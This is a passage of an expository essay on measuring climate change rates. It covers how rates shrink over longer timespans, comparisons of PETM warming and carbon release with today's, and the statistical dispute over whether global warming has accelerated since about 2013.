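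| Years between readings | Average change, up or down (°C) | Average rate (°C per century) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 800 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Every row correctly describes the same lake, but a researcher with only two readings misses the reversals. In the seventh century, for example, the lake cooled by 0.9 °C, more than the net change over the whole period. If the lake had warmed steadily by 0.1 °C per century, every row would show 0.1.

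How steeply the rate falls therefore depends on how much the process reverses direction. Researchers treat the rate as proportional to the timespan raised to some power, and that exponent describes the steepness.

- For a steady trend the exponent is 0, and the rate is the same over any timespan.
- For a random walk, in which each step goes up or down on the toss of a coin, it is −1/2, because the distance from the starting point grows only as the square root of the time.
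- For something that jitters around a fixed level it is −1. Two readings a thousand years apart then differ by no more, on average, than two readings a century apart, so ten times the timespan gives a tenth of the rate.

Watkins explains the effect by comparing it with the length of a coastline. The shorter the stick we use to measure round Great Britain, the more of the bays we follow and the longer the measured coast gets. For part of the summer of 2020, she also read a rain gauge that she never emptied, in which the water rose with rain and sank with evaporation. There too, the rates fell as the timespan grew.

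Geologists came across the problem first. In 1981 Peter Sadler compiled published rates at which sediment builds up, over timespans from minutes to 100 million years, and found that rates were lower over longer timespans. This happens because mud and sand arrive in bursts and erosion carries some of them away. According to *Self-affine time series*, a random walk predicts that the rate varies as the timespan to the power −1/2, but a model in which rivers switch channels and sediment spreads out gives −3/4, which fits Sadler's river data better.

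Philip Gingerich, a palaeontologist at the University of Michigan, applied the idea to biology. Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had proposed, in their theory of punctuated equilibria, that species barely change for long periods and then change quickly. Gingerich replied that their fast and slow rates came from the different timespans over which people had measured them, and the three argued about it through the 1980s. He wanted researchers to convert all rates of evolution to a timespan of one generation. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* reports that rates of change in human artefacts also fall as the measuring interval grows, and suggests that this could explain why technology appears to change faster in recent periods than in ancient ones.

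Researchers usually correct for differences in timespan by temporal scaling. They plot many rates against the timespans over which they were measured, fit a line, and use it to estimate what each rate would have been over one common timespan. Differences in timespan also complicate comparisons of extinction rates and of past and present warming.

### 194 temperature changes

Kemp and colleagues were the first to do this for temperature on a large scale. They collected 194 changes from 93 publications, the oldest from 476 million years ago, and recorded the size and timespan of each. Of these, 132 are changes in sea surface temperature, 31 come from land, and nine are global averages from the last 150 years. They used changes that the original researchers considered worth reporting, so the collection consists of marked warmings and coolings. They left out polar records because air temperature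 swings more widely near the poles.

Over timespans from a hundred years to more than ten million, the past rates fall as the timespan to the power −0.90, so a timespan ten times as long goes with a rate about eight times lower. Kemp and colleagues explain this as in the lake example: even a period of extreme warming contains pauses and reversals, which a coarse record can't capture. Before any rescaling, very few of the past rates exceed the modern average of 0.012 °C a year. Those few all come from the Holocene, where researchers can sometimes measure over less than 500 years, as we would expect if the timespan explained much of the difference between past and modern rates.

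Plotting rates against timespans produces a downward slope even when the magnitudes are random, because working out a rate means dividing by the timespan. The researchers recognised this problem. When they kept the timespans and shuffled the magnitudes among them, a strong relationship between rate and timespan appeared in all 10,000 trials. They therefore tested magnitude against timespan instead. Magnitude grows with timespan to the power 0.10, give or take 0.03, and the odds of a correlation that strong arising by chance are less than one in 100 billion. The slope barely changed when they added random errors with a spread of ±4 °C in magnitude and ±50% in timespan.

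The exponent for rates is then 0.10 − 1, or −0.90. Shuffled data would give about −1, so most of the fall comes from dividing by elapsed time, and only the remaining 0.10 carries information about the climate. An exponent of 0.10 means that a change measured over a thousand years is typically only about a quarter larger than one measured over a century. Compared with the three simple cases, the temperatures in this collection behave much more like jitter around a fixed level than like a random walk.

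Other research gave independent reason to expect an exponent like −0.90. Researchers have measured how much stronger the climate's slow fluctuations are than its fast ones, and they express the result as a spectral exponent, β. If β is between 1 and 3, the exponent for rates is (β − 3)/2. A value of −0.90 corresponds to a β of 1.2, which is within the published range of 0.8 to 2. But a β of 2, the upper end of that range, describes a random walk and gives an exponent of only −0.5.

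To check that the 194 changes were representative, Kemp and colleagues took 27 detailed records of sea-surface temperature from 20 drilling sites, together covering the last 13 million years. They calculated the difference between every pair of temperatures in each record, which gave more than 1.6 million changes. For timespans from 100 to about 100,000 years, the largest of these changes were about as large as the largest of the 194, except for the Permian-Triassic warming, which was far larger. They concluded that warming in the Permian-Triassic and the PETM probably exceeded current rates over decades, at least intermittently, and that people should be cautious about calling recent warming unprecedented.

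### A rescaled century of the PETM

Applying the rule to a single event can reverse the comparison with today. Suppose the PETM brought 6 °C of warming in 5,000 years. The simple rate is 0.12 °C per century, a tenth of the modern average of about 1.2 °C. A century is 0.02 of 5,000 years, so if magnitude scales with the timespan to the power 0.10, the expected warming in a century is 6 × 0.02^0.1, or about 4 °C. That is more than three times the modern average.

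This result depends mostly on the size of the PETM warming and very little on its speed, because the exponent is so close to −1. The rescaled warming in a century would be 3.5 °C if the onset took 20,000 years and 4.8 °C if it took 1,000 years. The simple rates in those two cases differ by a factor of 20, but the rescaled rates differ by a factor of less than 1.4.

The choice of exponent matters far more, as the table shows for the case of 6 °C in 5,000 years.

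| Assumed behaviour | Exponent for rates | Warming in a PETM century (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady warming | 0 | 0.12 |
| Random walk | −0.50 | 0.85 |
| Well-known warming events in the collection | −0.83 | 3.1 |
| All past changes in the collection | −0.90 | 4.1 |

With an exponent of about −0.59, the rule gives the same speed for the PETM century and the modern one. Published values of β allow exponents above and below −0.59, so the rule alone can't show which century was faster. There are also four reasons to doubt that −0.90 is the right exponent for this comparison.

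The past changes in the collection are local, whereas 6 °C is an estimate for the whole surface ocean. Short-term changes at single sites can be much larger than global ones, as in Greenland's sudden warmings, while over millions of years the two should be more alike. A rule fitted to single sites will therefore tend to exaggerate how much the whole planet could warm in a century. The nine modern figures are global averages, so the collection compares local records from the past with a less variable global measure of the present.

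Selecting marked changes probably pushes the exponent in the same direction. Given the errors in proxy temperatures, a researcher who found a change of 0.3 °C over a century would have little reason to report it. Small changes are most common over short timespans, and leaving them out raises the average there. The check against 1.6 million changes partly addresses this, because it includes the change between every pair of readings in the records, reported or not. But Kemp and colleagues compared the largest changes in that set, and the largest of so many differences between imperfect readings will owe some of their size to errors.

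A third difficulty is that the scaling counts coolings as well as warmings, so the 4 °C is the size of a change in either direction. If it were typical of a PETM century, about 26 of the onset's 50 centuries would have had to warm by 4 °C and 24 to cool by 4 °C, for a net rise of about 6 °C. That would be strange if the cause of the warming was steady. If 4 °C is instead the most that a century could bring, the calculation shows only that such a century was possible somewhere, not that the PETM contained one. The modern average comes from a sustained rise without such reversals.

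The last difficulty is finding a cause large enough to warm the whole planet by 4 °C in a century. The IPCC estimates that doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 2 to 5 °C of warming, so 4 °C within a century would take roughly a doubling or more. One model of the period, described below, starts with 834 parts per million in the air. Doubling that would add nearly 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon to the air, not counting what the sea and plants absorb. Estimates of the whole initial release range from 2,500 to 4,500 billion tonnes, so a large part of it would have had to arrive in a single century.

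The rule is even less reliable over decades, the timespan of Kemp and colleagues' most quoted conclusion, because their past data include no timespans shorter than a hundred years. Applied to a single year, the same formula gives 2.6 °C of warming for the PETM, about five times the cooling after Pinatubo.

None of this refutes their main point. Warming in some centuries of the PETM was surely faster than the average, so 0.12 °C per century is too low to compare with a modern century. The right figure for the global average is probably between that and 4 °C per century, but that range is too wide to tell whether the world ever warmed as fast during the PETM as it is warming now.

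### Timing the carbon without dating the mud

A release of carbon caused the PETM, so researchers can also judge the event's speed by how quickly the carbon came out. Their evidence for that rate does not depend on rescaling.

Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos (2016), in *Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years*, timed the release without dating the layers. They used two chemical signals in the same mud. A drop in carbon-13 marks the arrival of the carbon, and a drop in the heavy isotope oxygen-18 marks the warming of the water. The sea takes decades to centuries to heat up, so the warming lags behind a fast release, while in a slow release the two signals move together.

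They looked for the lag in a core from Millville, New Jersey, where the onset spans 24.8 centimetres of mud and the samples are about a quarter of a centimetre apart. They found no consistent lag, and estimated that any lag could span at most two samples, or just under half a centimetre.

The number of years that half a centimetre of mud represents depends on how long the onset lasted. If it lasted 2,000 years, the mud built up at about 12 centimetres per thousand years and two samples cover 38 years. But when Zeebe and colleagues released 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon over 2,000 years in a climate model, the sea surface warmed about 135 years after the carbon signal, and the core rules out a lag that long. Slower releases shorten the lag in the model and lengthen the time between samples in the core. The model and the core agree only once the release takes about 4,000 years.

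They therefore concluded that the initial release took at least 4,000 years. Spread over 4,000 years, 2,500 to 4,500 billion tonnes comes to 0.6 to 1.1 billion tonnes a year. People were releasing about 10 billion tonnes a year in 2014.

If the onset lasted 4,000 years, the Millville samples are about 40 years apart, so the method could have missed shorter bursts of carbon release. Zeebe and colleagues argue that any such bursts contributed little, because large ones would have left sudden steps in the carbon signal, and the core has none.

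The 4,000-year minimum is less certain than the method behind it. Kirtland Turner pointed out that it comes from one spot in a coarse model, the grid cell nearest to ancient New Jersey. She calculated the lag for every patch of ocean in the same model, with a larger release of almost 7,000 billion tonnes. When the release took 2,500 years, the average lag was 193 years, but in some places, especially near continents, it was as short as 47 years, the longest lag consistent with the core for a release of that length. When the release took 1,000 years, no patch had a short enough lag. The minimum therefore falls to about 2,500 years. Over that time, her larger release would average nearly 3 billion tonnes a year, still less than a third of today's rate.

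Other evidence supports a shorter duration. Turner and Ridgwell (2016), in *Development of a novel empirical framework for interpreting geological carbon isotope excursions*, based their method on the ocean's mixing time of about a thousand years. If carbon arrives faster than the deep sea can take it in, carbon-13 drops more in the air and surface water than in the ocean as a whole. They modelled releases lasting from one year to 10,000 years, with 834 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, to find how the ratio between the two drops depends on the duration. The best estimates for the PETM are a drop of 4.6 parts per thousand at the surface and 3.5 in the whole ocean, which suggests that the main release took less than 3,000 years.

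The estimates of those drops are uncertain, though. A review of 165 records found an average drop of 4.7 ± 1.5 parts per thousand on land and 2.8 ± 1.3 in the sea. Dissolved shells, mixed mud and changes in plants can all distort the measurements.

Early warming could weaken the argument from the missing lag. Frieling, Peterse and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread warming before and elevated barium burial during the Paleocene‐Eocene Thermal Maximum*, found that the sea surface warmed by about 2 °C worldwide before the carbon-13 began to drop. If the water was already warming for another reason, a lag behind the carbon would be harder to see, and a fast release could look like a slow one. Zeebe and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in their model runs but saw no clear sign of early warming at Millville.

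Even so, the estimates have drawn closer together. Kirtland Turner thinks a consensus is emerging that the carbon came out over "just a few thousand years", at about a tenth of today's rate. Jiang, Cui and colleagues summarise earlier modelling in *Millennial-timescale thermogenic CO2 release preceding the PETM*, giving a range of 0.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes a year for onsets lasting 3,000 to 20,000 years.

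The highest estimates of the PETM's total carbon release, above 13,000 billion tonnes, make sense only if much of the carbon came out after the onset, over tens of thousands of years. Releasing it all within 1,000 years, the shortest onset that the yearly layers off Norway allow, would give an average rate above today's. But Kirtland Turner argues that so much carbon at the onset would have heated and acidified the sea far more than any known record of the PETM shows.

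### Where the lines cross

In 2019, Gingerich applied the method he had used on evolution to the same question. *Earth may be 140 years away from reaching carbon levels not seen* (2019), the American Geophysical Union's announcement of his study, reports that people are releasing carbon nine to ten times as fast as it was released during the PETM. If emissions go on rising as they have since 1959, the total would reach 3,000 billion tonnes, the lowest estimate for the PETM, in 2159, and 7,126 billion, the highest, in 2278. The announcement also says that the pace of today's warming "far outstrips any climate event" since the dinosaurs died out, but the study compared rates of carbon release, not rates of warming.

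Gingerich plotted rates of carbon release against the timespans over which people had estimated them. For the PETM, the line slopes down, as usual. For modern emissions, it is almost flat because every year has added carbon, so the average rate over ten years is much like the rate over fifty. The PETM estimates cover 3,000 to 20,000 years. Gingerich extended the modern line to those timespans, where it gives rates nine to ten times the PETM estimates.

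Watkins uses the same graph to argue that the answer depends on the timespan. A flat line and a sloping line must cross somewhere, and on Gingerich's data they cross at about 178 years. Over longer timespans modern emissions are faster, and over shorter ones PETM emissions are, so the data support both Gingerich's conclusion and its opposite.

Watkins considers whether one of these rates could be the real one. Gingerich proposed a generation as the natural timespan for evolution, but the climate has no obvious equivalent. If we used ever shorter timespans instead, every process that goes up and down would have an infinite rate, just as the coast of Britain would be infinitely long. Or we could accept that such processes have no real rate apart from a timespan. She quotes the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who called the length of a coastline "an elusive notion".

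Watkins proposes three limits on the choice of timespan. First, it shouldn't lie so far from the data that the fitted line is too uncertain to trust. Second, it shouldn't be longer than the events. Third, it should suit the purpose, so someone who wants to know what will happen over the next 100 to 500 years should compare rates over 100 to 500 years. She allows that these limits may leave no acceptable timespan.

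They come close to doing so when applied to Gingerich's graph. The lines cross at 178 years, which is within the period people care about but about 17 times shorter than the shortest time span among the PETM estimates. A PETM line that matches today's rate at 178 years and is nine or ten times lower at several thousand years must have an exponent of about −0.6. Extending that line to a single year gives an implausible rate of roughly 200 billion tonnes of carbon per year, about what the rejected thirteen-year onset would have needed.

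The nine-to-ten-fold figure has the opposite defect. Burning 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year for 3,000 years would require 30,000 billion tonnes. Zeebe and colleagues cite estimates of at most 13,500 billion tonnes for all fossil fuel resources, which would last about 1,350 years at that pace. Gingerich's comparison therefore uses a modern rate that people could not sustain long enough to measure it over 3,000 years.

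The Millville core is more useful than either end of the graph because it bears directly on a timespan of about a century. To match a century of today's emissions, the PETM would have needed to release 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in a hundred years, which is 22 to 40% of the initial release that Zeebe and colleagues assume. A century takes up two or three samples at Millville, and a quarter of the whole drop in carbon-13 would have to fall within them. Burrowing animals could have blurred such a step, but the smooth decline makes one unlikely. Today's emissions are therefore probably faster than the PETM's over a century, though not necessarily ten times faster. The core can't show whether they are also faster over a decade or two.

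Another philosopher of science has replied that the rescaled PETM rates are poorly constrained, and that we should withhold judgement on any particular rate until better evidence arrives. One of his reasons is that the method assumes a single onset, a point on which researchers disagree. A record from ancient soils in Wyoming suggests two steps of about 1,500 years each, whereas Zeebe and colleagues see no sign of two steps at Millville. The philosopher adds that the closer the PETM's rates turn out to be to ours, the more useful the PETM will be as a partial guide to the future.

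A smaller carbon release came before the main one, by somewhere between 38,000 and more than 100,000 years. It was too brief to show up in deep-sea mud, and estimates of its length range from a few centuries to several thousand years. Jiang and colleagues studied it in sediment from a former shallow sea in western China. Their preferred dating gives an onset of about 7,000 years, which in their model requires about 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Because the dating was uncertain, they also tried onsets as short as 500 years. Releasing the same amount of carbon in 500 years would average nearly 3 billion tonnes a year, which is closer to today's rate than most estimates for the PETM itself.

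## Has the recent record left its earlier course?

Most of these comparisons with the deep past take today's rate of change to be the rate before 2015 or an average over a longer period. If the rate of warming has since risen from just under 0.2 °C per decade to about 0.35, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reports, those figures are out of date. But the last few points of any record may only be scatter around the old trend, and researchers have argued for three years about whether the recent warming is scatter or a faster trend.

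### How far a short trend can stray

Suppose the world warms at exactly 0.2 °C per decade, and each year falls above or below that line at random, typically by 0.1 °C, which is close to the scatter in the real record. A straight line fitted to a few of those years will have a slope somewhat different from 0.2 °C per decade. The typical size of that difference is called the standard error of the trend. In degrees per year, it is roughly the yearly scatter multiplied by √(12/n³), where n is the number of years, so a record three times as long has an error about five times smaller.

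| Length of record | Standard error (°C per decade) | Where 95 in 100 fitted trends fall if the true trend is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 0.15 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| 10 years | 0.11 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| 15 years | 0.06 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 30 years | 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.24 |

Even if the long-term rate of warming stayed constant, one decade could show almost no warming and another could warm twice as fast as the average.

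The table treats each year as independent, but a warm year tends to follow a warm year, partly because the ocean is slow to gain and lose heat. If this dependence were 0.6, a year 0.1 °C above the trend would be followed on average by one 0.06 °C above it. Ten such years contain less information than ten unrelated ones, so the trend is less certain. A dependence of 0.6 would double the standard error of a long record and raise that of a ten-year record by a little under half. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, estimated the dependence at only 0.09 to 0.19 for yearly global temperatures since 1970, which adds at most about a fifth to the error.

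Even if each year's temperature were independent of the others, ten years of raw data would be too few to show a rise from 0.2 to 0.35 °C per decade. The difference of 0.15 °C per decade is only about 1.4 times its standard error, and researchers usually require 2, a threshold that random variation exceeds about one time in twenty. Thirteen years would be enough, but only if researchers knew in advance when the faster warming would begin.

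### The price of picking the date afterwards

A date at which a trend changes is called a changepoint. Nobody knew the changepoint in advance, so people looked at the curve, saw where it seemed to bend, and compared the trends on either side. Someone who tries forty possible changepoints and keeps the one with the most striking change in trend will often find a striking change even in pure noise.

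Beaulieu and colleagues worked out how much stricter the test has to be. They generated 100,000 artificial records, each with a steady trend and the same kind of scatter as the real temperatures from 1970 to 2023. In each record they tried every changepoint except those very near the ends, and noted the largest difference in trend. That difference exceeded 3.1 standard errors in 5% of the records, even though their trends never changed, so they used 3.1 as their threshold instead of 2. In the example above, the higher threshold would lengthen the wait from thirteen years to about seventeen.

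They then tested the real data. In HadCRUT, the British record of global temperature, the strongest candidate for the start of a surge was 2012. The world warmed by 0.19 °C per decade up to that year and by 0.29 °C afterwards. The difference was 1.5 standard errors, too small to pass even the lenient test. The later rate would have had to reach 0.39 °C per decade to pass the strict one. None of the four datasets they examined showed a detectable surge.

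The paper notes that this does not rule out a surge. A 35% increase in the warming rate around 2010 would become detectable only in about 2035. How long to wait for that kind of certainty depends on the consequences of waiting, which is not a statistical question.

Fitting two separate lines that don't meet can also mislead. The planet's average temperature cannot jump overnight, but unconnected lines allow such a jump. In *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series*, Aghaei, Phillips and Kantz (2025) fitted pairs of unconnected lines to artificial data with a single trend. In about a fifth of cases, at least one of the two lines sloped downwards, and a large upward jump between them compensated.

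Both errors appear in a recent paper by Jin and Pu, according to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. They reported that the world warmed by 0.40 °C per decade from 2011 to 2025, double the rate for the whole period since 1971, and that the difference was significant in all five datasets. In *How not to detect warming acceleration* (2026), Hausfather points out that Jin and Pu tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and chose the one with the strongest contrast, apparently without raising the significance threshold. Their recent line also starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which makes it steeper. When he used a single line that bends in 2010, the recent rate was 0.32 °C per decade instead of 0.41.

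Hausfather then applied the procedure to 5,000 artificial records that all warmed steadily by 0.2 °C per decade. It found a significant acceleration in 22 to 34% of them, depending on how he compared the two trends. A sound test should do so in no more than 5%. In one of these records, warming appeared to speed up from 0.19 to 0.36 °C per decade in 2012, which looks almost exactly like the observed record. Hausfather thinks that warming has accelerated, but he objects to this way of proving it.

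### The pause and the surge

The same errors had earlier made warming seem to slow. A strong El Niño made 1998 exceptionally hot, so a trend line that begins that year starts high and comes out flat. For more than a decade, people who doubted that global warming was a serious problem cited this "pause" as evidence that warming had slowed or stopped. Many climate scientists also looked for causes of the slowdown, and proposed Pacific winds and small volcanic eruptions, among others.

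Beaulieu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a pause in global warming after 1998 "lacked a sound statistical basis". Studies that searched for changepoints found none around that year. Even a study that treated 1998 as a date known in advance, which makes a change easier to find, detected no difference between the trends before and after it.

In *Fact-check disputes claims of warming 'pause'*, Hausfather responded to later claims of a shorter pause, from 2015 to 2022. Eight years of data can prove little, because steady warming can easily produce a flat trend over that time, as the first row of the table shows. Other researchers now see the fastest warming ever measured starting close to 2015. Whether the period looks like a pause or a surge depends largely on whether the data end before or after the record heat of 2023 and 2024.

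Some who once warned against reading much into fifteen years of data now see an acceleration in little more than ten. Meanwhile, *No, ScienceDaily, Data Show No ‘Sharp Acceleration’ in Warming* (2026), on the sceptics' website Watts Up With That?, takes up the argument that short trends may be noise. The pause and the surge should be held to the same threshold, and on raw data to 2023 neither met it.

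### Taking out El Niño, volcanoes and the sun

More years of data or less scatter can improve a test. Foster and Rahmstorf chose to reduce the scatter. Much of the year-to-year variation has known causes that researchers measure independently. They track El Niño by the temperature of the tropical Pacific, volcanic eruptions by the haze they leave in the upper air, and the sun's output by the number of sunspots.

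They first drew a smooth curve through the monthly temperatures and estimated how much of the remaining variation each of the three causes explained, allowing for a delay of some months. They subtracted that part from the original data, drew a new smooth curve through the result, and repeated the estimate. After four repetitions the numbers had almost stopped changing. The adjusted record still has its warming trend, but the peaks that followed the El Niños of 1998, 2016 and 2024 are much lower.

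In the raw data to 2024, Foster and Rahmstorf, like Beaulieu and colleagues, found no acceleration at the usual 95% confidence level. In the adjusted data, a changepoint test found an acceleration in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five datasets, and a test for a curved trend was significant at the 98% level. The warming rate after the changepoint was 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade, depending on the dataset.

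This result depends partly on two exceptionally hot years, 2023 and 2024. Without them, the changepoint still reached 95% in the NASA and NOAA datasets, but not in HadCRUT, Berkeley Earth or ERA5, a European reconstruction that combines measurements with a weather model.

The main objection concerns the adjustment for natural variability. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026), a climate scientist at the Colorado School of Mines, calls the methods generally sound but stresses that the raw series shows no detectable acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf detected acceleration in an estimate of the long-term trend. Their estimate of natural variability is imperfect, and their tests treat the adjusted data as exact. If some of El Niño's warmth remains in the adjusted data for 2023 and 2024, which they accept is possible, it will count as acceleration.

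Lenssen also examined climate model simulations, which warmed on average by 0.18 °C per decade from 2000 to 2012 and by 0.30 °C from 2013 to 2025. The models therefore predict faster warming at about this time. But individual simulations vary so much that the two sets of trends overlap, and the change would often be undetectable in a single simulation.

Antonello Pasini raised a different objection, that Foster and Rahmstorf had not dealt properly with the dependence between successive years and might have found a false changepoint. In *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series* (2026), he applied a test that allows for this dependence to the same adjusted data and still found a departure around 2013–2014, with the rate doubled. This removes one doubt about the test, but it doesn't check the adjustment itself because he started from the adjusted series.

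Two analyses of data to 2025 partly answer Lenssen. They estimate the trend and the natural influences in a single calculation, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other. When Hausfather did this with the changepoint test, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the pace had never changed) was below 0.001. On raw data, the p-value was 0.06 for the average of six datasets, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 for the individual datasets. A change of pace is therefore close to detectable in the raw record alone, which it was not in 2023.

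The other analysis, *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026), is more cautious. It shows that a changepoint test cannot reliably date an acceleration, because the test will pick out a year of change even if warming sped up gradually and nothing happened in that year. Vera-Valdés therefore tested for a gradual curve in the trend rather than an abrupt change, allowing for the effects of El Niño and the sun. The curve was statistically significant in all five datasets from 1970 to 2025.

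He then asked when an analyst could first have detected a change. Rerunning the test every month as new data arrives creates many chances for a false alarm, so he raised the threshold to account for 432 monthly reruns since 1990. NOAA's dataset still passed from July 2023, NASA's from September 2023 and ERA5 from July 2024, but HadCRUT and Berkeley Earth never did. Without the adjustment for El Niño and the sun, none of the five ever passed.

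These results explain most of the disagreement. Beaulieu and colleagues used data to 2023, when the signal was only just emerging in some datasets, and did not adjust for El Niño. Foster and Rahmstorf had another year of data and did adjust for it. The stricter threshold is also debatable. It is the right one for dating the first detection, but checking only whether the whole record to 2025 shows a curve is a single test, and all five datasets pass it.

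There is also a physical reason to expect acceleration. Sulphur pollution forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, and countries have been reducing it. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that the total outside push on the climate grew 50% faster in the 2010s than in the 2000s, mainly for this reason. Beaulieu and colleagues note that a date suggested by independent evidence needs to meet only the lenient threshold. But sulphur pollution fell gradually, so its decline doesn't single out 2013 or any other year.

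Together, this evidence makes it likely that warming has sped up, though some of those closest to the dispute are more cautious. In Tandon's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (2026), Beaulieu calls the agreement across datasets reassuring but says that the acceleration "may prove temporary". Her co-author Robert Lund was even less sure that warming has accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

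### How fast is it now?

Researchers disagree more about the size of the acceleration than about whether it exists. The estimates below all describe the present or roughly the last decade.

| Analysis | How it measures the present rate | °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Vera-Valdés | gentle curve, El Niño and sun allowed for | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf | steadily steepening curve, adjusted data | 0.25 to 0.29 |
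| Foster and Rahmstorf | line with one bend, adjusted data | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Hausfather | line with one bend in 2012, raw data | 0.35 |
| Hausfather | separate line for 2011 to 2025, raw data | 0.41 |
| Vera-Valdés | curve whose shape the data decide | 0.33 to 0.45 |

Much of the spread comes from the shape each analyst assumes. A curve that steepens steadily from 1970 can't steepen much in the last ten years without fitting the earlier years badly, whereas a line with one bend puts the whole change after the bend. Foster and Rahmstorf checked both against simple ten-year trends and found the bent line matched much better. But ten-year trends are noisy, as the first table shows.

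Tamino (2026), in *How Fast is Earth Warming?*, compared three ways of fitting the years since 2011 and concluded that the warming rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.6 °C per decade. Tamino is the blogging name of Grant Foster, who helped show that warming has accelerated but puts very wide limits on how much. He adds that even at the low end, the world passes 2 °C by 2050.

Hausfather doubts that the underlying rate is as high as 0.35. He prefers the 0.27 that he and others estimated for 2015 to 2024 in an annual climate assessment, and he calls removing El Niño's effect "more of an art than a science". Michael Mann rejects the claim that warming has accelerated in the last ten years. He accepts that the rate has risen since the 1970s as pollution fell, but attributes the recent spikes to El Niño. "The planet is warming at a roughly constant rate and that's bad enough," he told CNN. Piers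 Forster, who leads the annual assessment, prefers to speak of unprecedented rates of warming, because "accelerating" implies that the pace will keep increasing.

Whether the true rate of warming is 0.2 or 0.35 °C per decade, it is far above the simple rates of the ancient warmings, and the uncertainty about how to rescale those ancient rates is much larger than a factor of two. The difference matters more for the near future. From 1.4 °C, the world would reach 2 °C in thirty years at the lower rate and in about seventeen at the higher one.

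### The heat of 2026

In January, Berkeley Earth forecast that 2026 would be roughly the fourth-warmest year on record (Eos, 2026). By early November, Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, estimated a 67% chance that it would pass 2024 on the average of six datasets, while the EU's Copernicus service estimated a 20% chance that it would equal or pass 2024 (Hürriyet Daily News, *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record*, 2026).

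November 2026 was 2.05 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century in the ERA5 data. According to Hausfather's *The first month above 2C* (2026), the previous monthly high in that record, which begins in 1940, was 1.77 °C. He estimates that 2026 will match 2024, at about 1.6 °C, and thinks 2027 will almost certainly be warmer than either. Other datasets can differ by up to 0.1 °C, so some may not show November above 2 °C.

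The strongest El Niño in the instrumental record is under way, so most of November's excess over earlier years is not evidence of a faster trend. The month was 0.59 °C above the long-term trend, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 °C at the peak of earlier big El Niños. Adding the 2016 El Niño spike to today's trend would already give about 1.9 °C.

The trend itself rose by 0.34 °C in the eleven years between those two events, but measuring the acceleration with the new data will require care. A line that starts in 1998 is too flat because it begins on an El Niño peak, and a line that ends in 2026 or 2027 will be too steep for the same reason. In a thirteen-year line, an extra 0.1 °C in the final year raises the slope by about 0.03 °C per decade. Adjusting for El Niño should remove most of this. But the adjustment assumes that the warming is proportional to the strength of the event, and the ratio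 is estimated from weaker events. If a record El Niño warms the world by more than this ratio predicts, the excess will look like acceleration.

### A climate that wanders by itself

Everything so far assumes that the dependence between years fades quickly. With a dependence of 0.19, this year's scatter has almost no effect on the scatter three years from now. But the climate may have a long memory, meaning that the dependence fades slowly. It could then drift for decades without any outside cause, and an apparent trend could be part of that drift.

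The idea of long memory goes back to Harold Edwin Hurst, who studied how high to build dams. He found that reservoir levels varied more over long periods than they would if each year were independent. Franzke and Yuan (2017) explain in *Why is scaling important?* that in a record with long memory, even distant years are related, so long excursions from the average are likely and some look like trends. Most trend studies assume a short memory and will therefore call too many trends significant.

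The strength of the memory is often given as an exponent, H, which is 0.5 when distant years are unrelated and higher when they are related. The scatter of an average over n years shrinks as n to the power H − 1. If single years scatter by 0.1 °C, averages over a century scatter by 0.01 °C when H is 0.5 and by about 0.03 °C when H is 0.75, the value in Franzke and Yuan's example. Even the larger scatter is tiny next to the warming since the nineteenth century, which the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* puts at 1.37 °C in 2025.

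A defender of the objection can answer that this argument is circular. The 0.1 °C is the scatter around a rising line, and if the rise is itself part of the natural variation, the climate's natural scatter is much larger. The arithmetic alone can't settle this, but other evidence can. A climate that naturally varies by more than a degree in 150 years should have done so in other centuries too, and the IPCC found no half-century in the last 2,000 years that warmed as fast as the latest one.

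The ocean is gaining heat, and Tandon reports that the largest yearly gains have come since 2020. If the air had warmed only because the ocean gave up heat, the ocean would be cooling. The gap between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it sends back to space has doubled in recent decades, according to the University of Leeds, and is now at a record high. A planet that had warmed by chance would normally radiate more heat and lose energy until it cooled again.

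Franzke and Yuan add that long memory makes a trend more uncertain in both directions, so the true trend could also be much larger than the measured one. Sceptics who cite long memory tend to leave this out.

The objection has more force against the recent acceleration than against the warming as a whole, because a modest wander could produce a difference of 0.15 °C per decade over ten years. Beaulieu and colleagues did not test for long memory, saying that identifying it requires long records. Aghaei and colleagues simulated it for single places and found that it barely affected how well they could date a real change in a seventy-year record. Their estimate was within five years of the true date half the time. But stronger memory made them more likely to see a change where none existed. With H at 0.65, a typical value for temperature, they correctly recognised a single trend 88% of the time.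 Their simulated change came in the middle of the record, where a change is much easier to detect than near the end.

### One harbour or the whole sea

People have a similar argument about sea level, where the answer depends heavily on whether they look at one coast or the whole ocean. Tide gauges record the height of the sea at particular harbours. An analyst who tests them one at a time may find that few show a significant acceleration and conclude that the sea is rising at its old pace.

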